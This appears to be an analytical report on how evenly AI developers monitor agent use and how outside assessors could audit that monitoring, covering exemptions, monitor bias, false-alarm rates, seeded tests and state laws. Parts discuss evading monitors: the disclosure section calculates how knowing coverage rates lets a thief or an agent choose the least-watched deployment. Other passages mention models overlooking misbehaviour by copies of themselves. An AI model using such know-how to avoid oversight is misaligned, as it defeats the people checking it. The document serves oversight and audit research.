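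Both developers have responded with systems that search for patterns without requiring their own staff to read the data. OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The table compares the main arrangements.

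| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are stored | Who can review a flagged case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere at OpenAI | OpenAI gets a signal but not the content |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer; OpenAI sees the category and severity |
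| Anthropic's Fable models, default | With Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Fable, temporary zero retention | Nowhere at Anthropic | No stored content to review |
| Fable, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it wishes | The customer |

Anthropic's policy page *Covered Models* describes the zero-retention option as a temporary step for eligible customers moving to the new safeguards. Live filters still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the option. OpenAI can also end zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model after written notice, for example to investigate a severe risk. It may then keep and read the content its classifiers flag.

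A bank and an individual can therefore make the same series of requests to the same model and face different checks. The exemption is openly stated and has a valid privacy reason, so it is closer to prioritising than to favouritism. Large companies also often monitor their own staff, but they are not necessarily low-risk. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

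Confidentiality is a good reason to restrict who reads the data, but a weaker reason to skip checks across requests. The new systems appear to allow both restricted access and these checks, so complete exemptions will become harder to justify as more customers can use them. The response to a flag may still differ. An employer has good reason to act on a warning that an employee is misusing the model, but if the misuse is company policy, the warning goes to the people responsible. OpenAI at least learns the type and severity of the problem and can decide whether to act, while Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

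Cloud companies that resell access to models can also affect how use is monitored. Anthropic applies its retention rule wherever it offers its models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by changing supplier. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft lets eligible customers with highly sensitive data apply to use OpenAI's models without the usual storage and human review of their prompts. It warns that this may make abuse detection less accurate. Customers can adjust the content filters themselves but need Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off.

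### Approved partners, governments and open-weight models

Some customers get looser limits because their work requires them. A company that tests its own defences may need a model to write an attack that the usual filters would block. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners without cyber safeguards. The public gets Claude Fable 5, which ai.rud.is describes as the same model with broader filters.

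The 30-day retention rule also covers Mythos, and Anthropic's policy page lists the temporary zero-retention option only for Fable models. Partners therefore have more freedom to act but less opportunity to avoid later review. This is better than the contractors' arrangement, where a single setting removed both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. But the limits still depend on whom the developer approves, so two security firms with equally good reasons could face different limits if only one has a partnership.

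Outsiders know less about government use. Anthropic built separate models for American national security agencies and said in *Claude Gov Models for U.S. National Security Customers* (2025) that these models refuse less often when working with classified information. Only people with the right clearance may read records on a classified network, so the developer's ordinary reviewers cannot check them. The secrecy may be unavoidable, but a government can use agents for surveillance or military planning, where misuse could do exceptional harm. Monitoring these agents would require someone who has clearance but does not answer to the officials using them.

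Developers cannot monitor open-weight models that people run on their own or rented computers, because no prompts or answers return to the company that trained the model. Anyone can download such a model and remove whatever safeguards came with it. The person running the agent may monitor it, as may a cloud company that rents out the hardware, but neither has to tell the developer what they find. As a result, two people who do the same thing have different chances of detection depending only on which model they chose. This also limits what strict monitoring of commercial models can achieve, because some people who want to avoid it can switch to open-weight models.

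### Do model monitors judge evenly?

Even with equal coverage, a monitoring model may judge similar records differently. Researchers have tested this mainly on models that grade the quality of answers, which is a related but different task.

Language considerably affects the verdicts of AI models used as judges. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu, 2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. It measured whether a model reached the same verdict in each language using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was about 0.3. For a judge that passes half of all answers, this would mean that two language versions of the same answer receive the same verdict only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was especially poor for languages with little training data, and larger models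 were not reliably more consistent.

An AI model's judgment of a text can vary with its dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, on texts in African American Language and on versions in mainstream American English. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and often gave them lower scores. A monitor with a similar bias could mistake a user's ordinary phrasing for a sign of bad intent. This has not been shown for monitors of coding agents, whose records consist largely of code and commands.

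A monitor's verdict may also depend on which model it is judging. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models related to them, such as those trained on text the judges wrote. A company that used one developer's model to monitor agents from several developers might therefore flag some agents more than others for the same conduct.

Developers often use their own models as monitors, so they have a particular reason to worry about this. In its April update, Anthropic described small tests of whether a model would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and reported nothing concerning. But a model had written the scenarios, which were probably not very realistic, and an earlier Claude model did most of the grading. Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading records themselves and found few important misses. They had chosen a substantial minority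 of these records by methods that did not depend on the models' scores. This is stronger evidence because it does not rely on one Claude model's assessment of another, although the researchers read only a tiny part of the traffic.

None of these studies measured whether monitors flag real agents at different rates depending on the user's language or dialect, or on the agent's developer. They give good reason to test for such differences, but they do not show that any developer's monitor has them.

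### Why longer runs set off more alarms

A perfectly consistent monitor can still produce a large disparity if it checks every step of a run. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each harmless step, whoever is using the agent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n steps is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the chance of a false alarm per step. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* uses the same formula for the chance that a system flags at least one innocent person among n people.

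| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 500 | 39.4% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% |

Two teams might each have agents that carry out 100,000 harmless steps, one team in 2,000 runs of 50 steps and the other in 50 runs of 2,000 steps. A monitor might raise about 100 false alarms for each team, yet flag about 98 of the first team's 2,000 runs and about 43 of the second team's 50. A manager who saw only the share of flagged runs would conclude that the second team's agents almost always misbehaved.

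Real false alarms are less independent than the formula assumes. A monitor confused by an unusual but harmless file may raise ten alarms in one run and none in the next, so fewer long runs would be flagged than the formula predicts. The effect can still be large. Anthropic's fuller monitor read a quarter of the actions in common scaffolds and flagged about 1% of the exchanges it read. In a run of 200 actions, it would read about 50, giving a 39.5% chance of at least one flag if the flags were independent. Some of those flags would be correct, and the second stage is meant to discard most of the others.

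Part of the difference between short and long runs is justified, because a long run has more opportunities to go wrong. If each step had a 0.01% chance of a real violation, 0.5% of 50-step runs and 18% of 2,000-step runs would contain at least one. The developer should expect more correct flags on long runs, but an innocent user with a long task will also attract far more suspicion than one with a short task.

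The developer should keep the same standard of evidence for every step, however long the run, but count alarms per thousand steps as well as per run. A person should also review the flagged step before the developer restricts the user, so that the length of a task does not count as evidence against the user. Requiring stronger evidence at each step of a long run would reduce false alarms, but to bring the chance of a false alarm in a 2,000-step run down to 4.9%, the chance per step would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0025%, a fortyfold reduction. The monitor would then probably miss more real violations in long runs, where an agent often works for hours without supervision.

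## How outsiders could test the monitoring of AI agents

The methods that exposed uneven student grant checks and tax audits also work on AI agents, and some are cheaper and more precise when used this way. An auditor can give an agent the same task a thousand times, or give a monitor two copies of a record that differ only in the user's language. But the developer owns the agent, the monitor and the logs, so most of these tests need the developer's permission.

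Auditors also can't rely on complaints to decide where to look. DUO's students knew that inspectors had visited them, and their lawyers could compare cases. Users may never find out that their agents are being watched closely, and those whose agents aren't watched have no reason to object. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar difficulty with job advertisements that employers could show only to men. A lawyer for the excluded job seekers explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

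### How each method carries over

| Method | What is easier with agents | What is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | The developer can count every logged run, so nobody has to estimate the comparison population | Outsiders don't have the count |
| Outcome test | Reviewers can check an alert against the agent's full record | Hit rates still mislead when risk is spread differently across deployments |
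| Threshold test | The score that triggers an alert is a setting that an auditor can read | The people who review alerts have no such setting |
| Paired test | Identical cases cost almost nothing to produce | An agent or monitor may recognise an artificial case |
| Random checks | Auditors can read unwatched runs months later | Some deployments keep no records |

Random checks benefit most from stored records. The record of an unwatched run stays the same until someone reads it, whereas nobody can now establish what an uninvestigated benefit claimant did five years ago. If the developer kept the record and it is complete, this largely removes the problem of not knowing what unchecked cases contained.

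### What users can learn without access

Users can run a paired test by sending matched requests from different types of account or in different languages. The requests must be harmless but close enough to what the filters are meant to block that some will be blocked. Suppose volunteers send the same 300 requests from business accounts and from personal accounts, and the developer blocks 30 of the business requests and 51 of the personal ones. That gap of 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12, would be good evidence that the live filters are uneven. The test can't assess monitoring done afterwards from records, because users don't see those alerts.

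Such testing may break the developer's terms of use, and the volunteers may lose their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practice.

Outsiders could also collect records of banned accounts. If volunteers collected 200 bans and 120 of the users wrote mainly in languages other than English, the ban rate for those users could be higher or lower than for English speakers, depending on their share of all users. If that share is 40%, their rate is 2.25 times as high, but only the developer knows the share. The banned users who respond to a call for records are also not a random sample. As with the survey of DUO students' lawyers, the result could justify an investigation but not replace one. Developers could make this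 evidence much more useful by publishing bans, appeals and reversals by country and language.

Outsiders can learn from published policies which customers a developer exempts on purpose, such as those with zero data retention, but not which ones it exempts by accident. The setting that switched off the filters for Anthropic's contractors was a mistake, so it would not have appeared in any policy.

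### Listing the deployments and their counts

An assessor working inside the company can start with a list of every deployment (each separate setting in which agents run), including those exempt from monitoring. For each exemption, the assessor should ask who approved it, when and why. A dated approval with a stated reason can help distinguish a deliberate exemption from an oversight, and lets someone judge whether the reason is good.

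Even the developer may not know of every deployment, so the assessor can check the list against records kept for another purpose, such as logs of computing use. If the company's chips ran agents for 100,000 hours and the listed deployments account for 96,000, the assessor has 4,000 hours left to trace.

The next step is to get the same counts for every deployment. This table shows a month at a hypothetical developer.

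| | Coding agents | Research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Runs the monitor read | 990,000 (99%) | 10,000 (20%) |
| Alerts | 990 | 20 |
| Alerts a person reviewed | 495 (50%) | 4 (20%) |
| Reviewed alerts that led to a penalty or a fix | 50 | 1 |

The assessor needs the underlying records as well as the totals, because totals can hide how missing data was counted. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found a small example when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of a model, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The same mistake in a monitoring table would count a run with no record as a run with no alert, which would make the least-monitored deployment look the safest.

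### Reading runs drawn by lot

The assessor then draws runs at random for people outside the company to read. The developer should commit to the list of runs before the draw so that no one can remove an awkward run afterward. It could do this by giving the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would change if anyone edited the list.

A single sample of the whole company's runs would include few from the smaller deployments. Out of 1,000 runs from the developer in the table, only about 48 would come from the research agents. Outsiders would do better to sample each deployment separately and include runs that the monitor never read. The reviewers shouldn't know which runs the monitor flagged, and a second reviewer should judge some of the same runs to show how often people disagree. If a model does the first reading, it should come from a different developer, since AI judges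 tend to favour related models.

If reviewers read 3,000 runs from one deployment and find nothing, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. At ten minutes a run, that takes 500 hours.

Suppose instead that they read 3,000 of the coding runs that the monitor had passed as harmless, and find three violations. Each run they read represents about 330 passed runs, so they would estimate that the monitor missed about 1,000 violations in the month. But with only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 2,900. If all 990 alerts were correct, the monitor caught between 25% and 83% of violations, which is too wide a range to compare two deployments.

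### Placing seeded tests

Seeded tests can measure the catch rate more precisely because the assessor decides how many violations there are. A seeded test is a harmless case with a known right answer, placed in the stream to see whether the monitor flags it. In one such test, an agent might copy a decoy password file or switch off a log that records nothing.

The assessor should agree on the kinds of test with a few senior people at the developer, so that no agent damages a real system and nobody bans the test accounts. The staff who handle alerts should not know about the tests. The assessor should keep the tests' exact wording and timing secret, or the developer could adjust the monitor to catch those particular tests.

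Suppose the assessor runs 400 tests in each of two deployments, and the monitor catches 360 in one and 320 in the other. The catch rates are 90% and 80%. The 95% interval for the gap is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of tests. The square root is 0.025, so the interval runs from about 5 to 15 percentage points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. With 50 tests in each deployment and the same catch rates, the interval runs from about −4 to 24 points. The developer and the assessor could then fairly disagree about whether the monitor is equally good in both places or much worse in one.

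The number of tests needed rises steeply as the gap gets smaller. This table gives the number of tests needed for an 80% chance of detecting each gap.

| True catch rates | Tests needed in each deployment |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 |

These figures assume that the tests are independent. An assessor might write 20 scenarios and produce 20 variations of each, and a monitor that misses one variation will often miss the others. If the correlation between variations is 0.2, the 400 tests provide only as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 83, independent ones, and the interval for the 10-point gap widens to between −1 and 21 points. Using the same scenarios in both deployments recovers some of the lost precision, because a hard scenario lowers both catch rates.

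It also matters where the tests enter the system. If the assessor hands them directly to the monitor, they measure only its judgement. If they go into live traffic, they also measure whether the monitor reads the run and whether a person reviews the alert. Suppose the catch rates of 90% and 80% come from tests handed directly to the monitors of the coding and research agents in the earlier table. The chance that a person sees a harmful run is then:

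- coding agents: 99% × 90% × 50% = 45%
- research agents: 20% × 80% × 20% = 3%

A harmful run by a coding agent is about 14 times as likely to reach a person as one in the other deployment, although the monitor performs almost equally well in both. An audit of the monitor alone would miss nearly all of this gap. The calculation assumes that harmful runs are no more likely than others to be read or reviewed. If staff look at the worst alerts first, both percentages would be higher. Tests in live traffic would show whether they do.

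Testers have to spread live tests out over time. The research agents normally produce 20 alerts a month, and 400 live tests would add about 64. The reviewers would notice that many extra alerts in one month, but about five a month for a year would be less conspicuous.

### Comparing users and languages

An assessor who wanted 400 tests for every combination of five deployments, four classes of user and ten languages would need 80,000 tests. A smaller design assigns each test at random to one deployment, one class and one language. A total of 4,000 tests would then provide about 800 for each deployment, 1,000 for each class of user and 400 for each language. This is enough for the main comparisons, but each of the 200 combinations would have only about 20 tests. A failure that affected only contractors writing in Portuguese would probably go unnoticed, as bias against migrant women could have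 in Amsterdam.

Ten languages can be paired in 45 ways. Even if the monitor treats all ten the same, about two of those pairs would show a statistically significant gap by chance. The assessor should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance and repeat the test for any surprising result.

Uneven false alarms are a separate problem, and testing for them requires runs that the monitor should not flag. An assessor could take 500 harmless runs from real records, translate the user's instructions from English into Swahili and change nothing else. Suppose the monitor flags 35 runs in both versions, 15 only in English and 40 only in Swahili. If language made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur in about one in a thousand such tests. Replaying the English records would show how often the monitor gives different results for identical input.

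Replaying a record tests the monitor alone. If the assessor runs the whole task again in Swahili, the agent may behave differently too, so an extra alert could be correct. Both tests are useful, but the assessor must check whether extra alerts in a rerun come from the agent making more mistakes or from the monitor flagging the same behavior more often.

### Following alerts to a decision

Even if alert rates are equal across classes of user, enforcement is uneven if the developer acts on some alerts and ignores similar ones. The assessor should therefore follow a sample of confirmed alerts from each class to their outcome. Suppose that, of 100 confirmed alerts of similar severity in each class, the developer restricted 60 individual users but only 20 business customers. The gap is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 52. The developer might be able to justify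 the gap, for example if the businesses had dealt with the employees responsible, but it would have to produce evidence of this.

The assessor should find out who receives alerts about the people who run the system, such as a senior executive or the team that maintains the monitor, and whether the recipient can close those alerts alone. If alerts go only to the customer, as under Anthropic's arrangement for businesses that store their own data, the assessor needs the customer's help to follow them.

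A pass applies only to the version audited, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, a developer that moves its monitor to a new model would have to repeat the seeded tests.

### Terms of access for outside assessors

Almost all of these steps depend on what the developer allows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows what terms companies have been willing to accept. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which of this information became public, but had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication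 as a courtesy.

METR openly acknowledges the weaknesses of these terms. Any company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it, so readers of such a report cannot tell whether a company with bad results took part and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR seldom contested redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons would seriously limit a study of uneven monitoring, because they are its main result.

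One company has since given outsiders more access. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Seeded tests fit this advice because another assessor could run the same set a year later.

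Anthropic kept the right to require redactions, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR could say so and describe the important redactions in general terms. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public, as it did in a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

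These terms protected METR's conclusions better than its evidence. An audit of monitoring could still be useful under such terms, because a regulator or customer would learn that one deployment is watched much less closely than another, even if the report did not name the less-watched one. The audit would be less useful if the developer could also choose the sample or hide that it had redacted something.

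Even with the best access now available, an assessor has to trust the company to some extent. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. They say an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest level, but that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An assessor can detect an incomplete list of deployments by checking computing records, but a determined developer could falsify the records too.

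### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
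| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidentially to the state | Confidentially to the state | Confidentially to the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

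*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the Californian law, requires the developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This is the closest the law comes to requiring disclosure about monitoring. It doesn't require coverage rates, a list of exemptions or results by class of user. The developer's quarterly summaries of internal risk might contain some of this, but they are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal risk assessments public, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The amendments that dropped this provision also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although contractors may be the first to notice that a company's safeguards don't apply to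 them.

Incident reports would reveal few gaps in monitoring. A critical safety incident generally involves either death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent mistakenly deleting jobs on an unmonitored cluster would probably not qualify as one.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties, but developers must describe their practices "in detail" and can be fined for breaking their own framework. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to use that power to ask for coverage figures,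 but the law doesn't require it to.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, confirms that neither of the other states has an equivalent. The May 2026 text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed into law in July, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend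 on the result. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

This audit could expose uneven monitoring only if the developer had promised more even coverage. If the developer stated in its framework that monitors cover all internal agents, an auditor who found an unmonitored cluster would have to report it, but the same cluster might pass if the developer had promised only "appropriate monitoring". The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, and regulators would need to insist on specific commitments. None of the three laws deals with the opposite fault, in which a monitor wrongly flags one group of users more often than another, because that is not a catastrophic risk.

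### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers and employees can reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations, but much of the audit doesn't require this. Counts contain no conversations, and the assessor can round them and leave out very small groups, as the Dutch statistics office did with DUO's students. Seeded tests use only invented material, so they also work for customers whose data the developer doesn't keep. Random review does require reading real conversations, but reviewers could do this on the company's premises without taking copies. Where the content is too sensitive, they could read a model's summaries instead, although a summary may leave out what the monitor missed.

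Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing how a model works than to disclosing how much of its traffic a monitor reads. Anthropic wanted its redactions in METR's November assessment to protect information that could help competitors build better models. Coverage rates are unlikely to help them do so, and Anthropic has published many of its own. The number of runs could reveal how much business a company does, but percentages would be enough for most purposes.

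Every outside assessor is another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who sees the most sensitive, but attackers still target it. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key in March that gave paid access to public models, and in May had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A full list of a developer's unmonitored deployments would be more valuable to an attacker than the key or the internal data, which is a good reason to keep that list on the developer's own systems.

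### Would disclosure help people avoid the monitor?

Publishing coverage figures could show a dishonest employee, or an agent that has read them, where to act. Suppose a monitor reads 25% of runs in one deployment and 1% in another with the same amount of traffic, and that someone needs ten runs to steal a file. The chance of at least one of those runs being read would be 94% in the first deployment and 10% in the second. A thief who didn't know the rates and chose at random would face an average chance of 52%, while one who knew them could lower it to 10% by choosing the second deployment.

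Keeping the rates secret helps a lot in this example, but only because coverage is so uneven. If the developer spread the same amount of reading equally, the monitor would read 13% of runs in each deployment, and the chance would be 75% wherever the thief went. Publishing the rates would then not help a thief choose a deployment. Insiders are also the most likely to know about a gap already, so secrecy may mislead outsiders more than it misleads thieves.

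Some differences in coverage are justified, and developers can't close every gap at once. An assessor could report an open gap immediately to the company's board and a regulator, and publish it once the developer has fixed it or a deadline has passed. Without the deadline, a developer could keep a gap secret by leaving it open, and would have less reason to fix it. The assessor could immediately publish overall coverage, the number of exemptions and the results of seeded tests for broad classes of user, since a thief couldn't learn from them which cluster to use.
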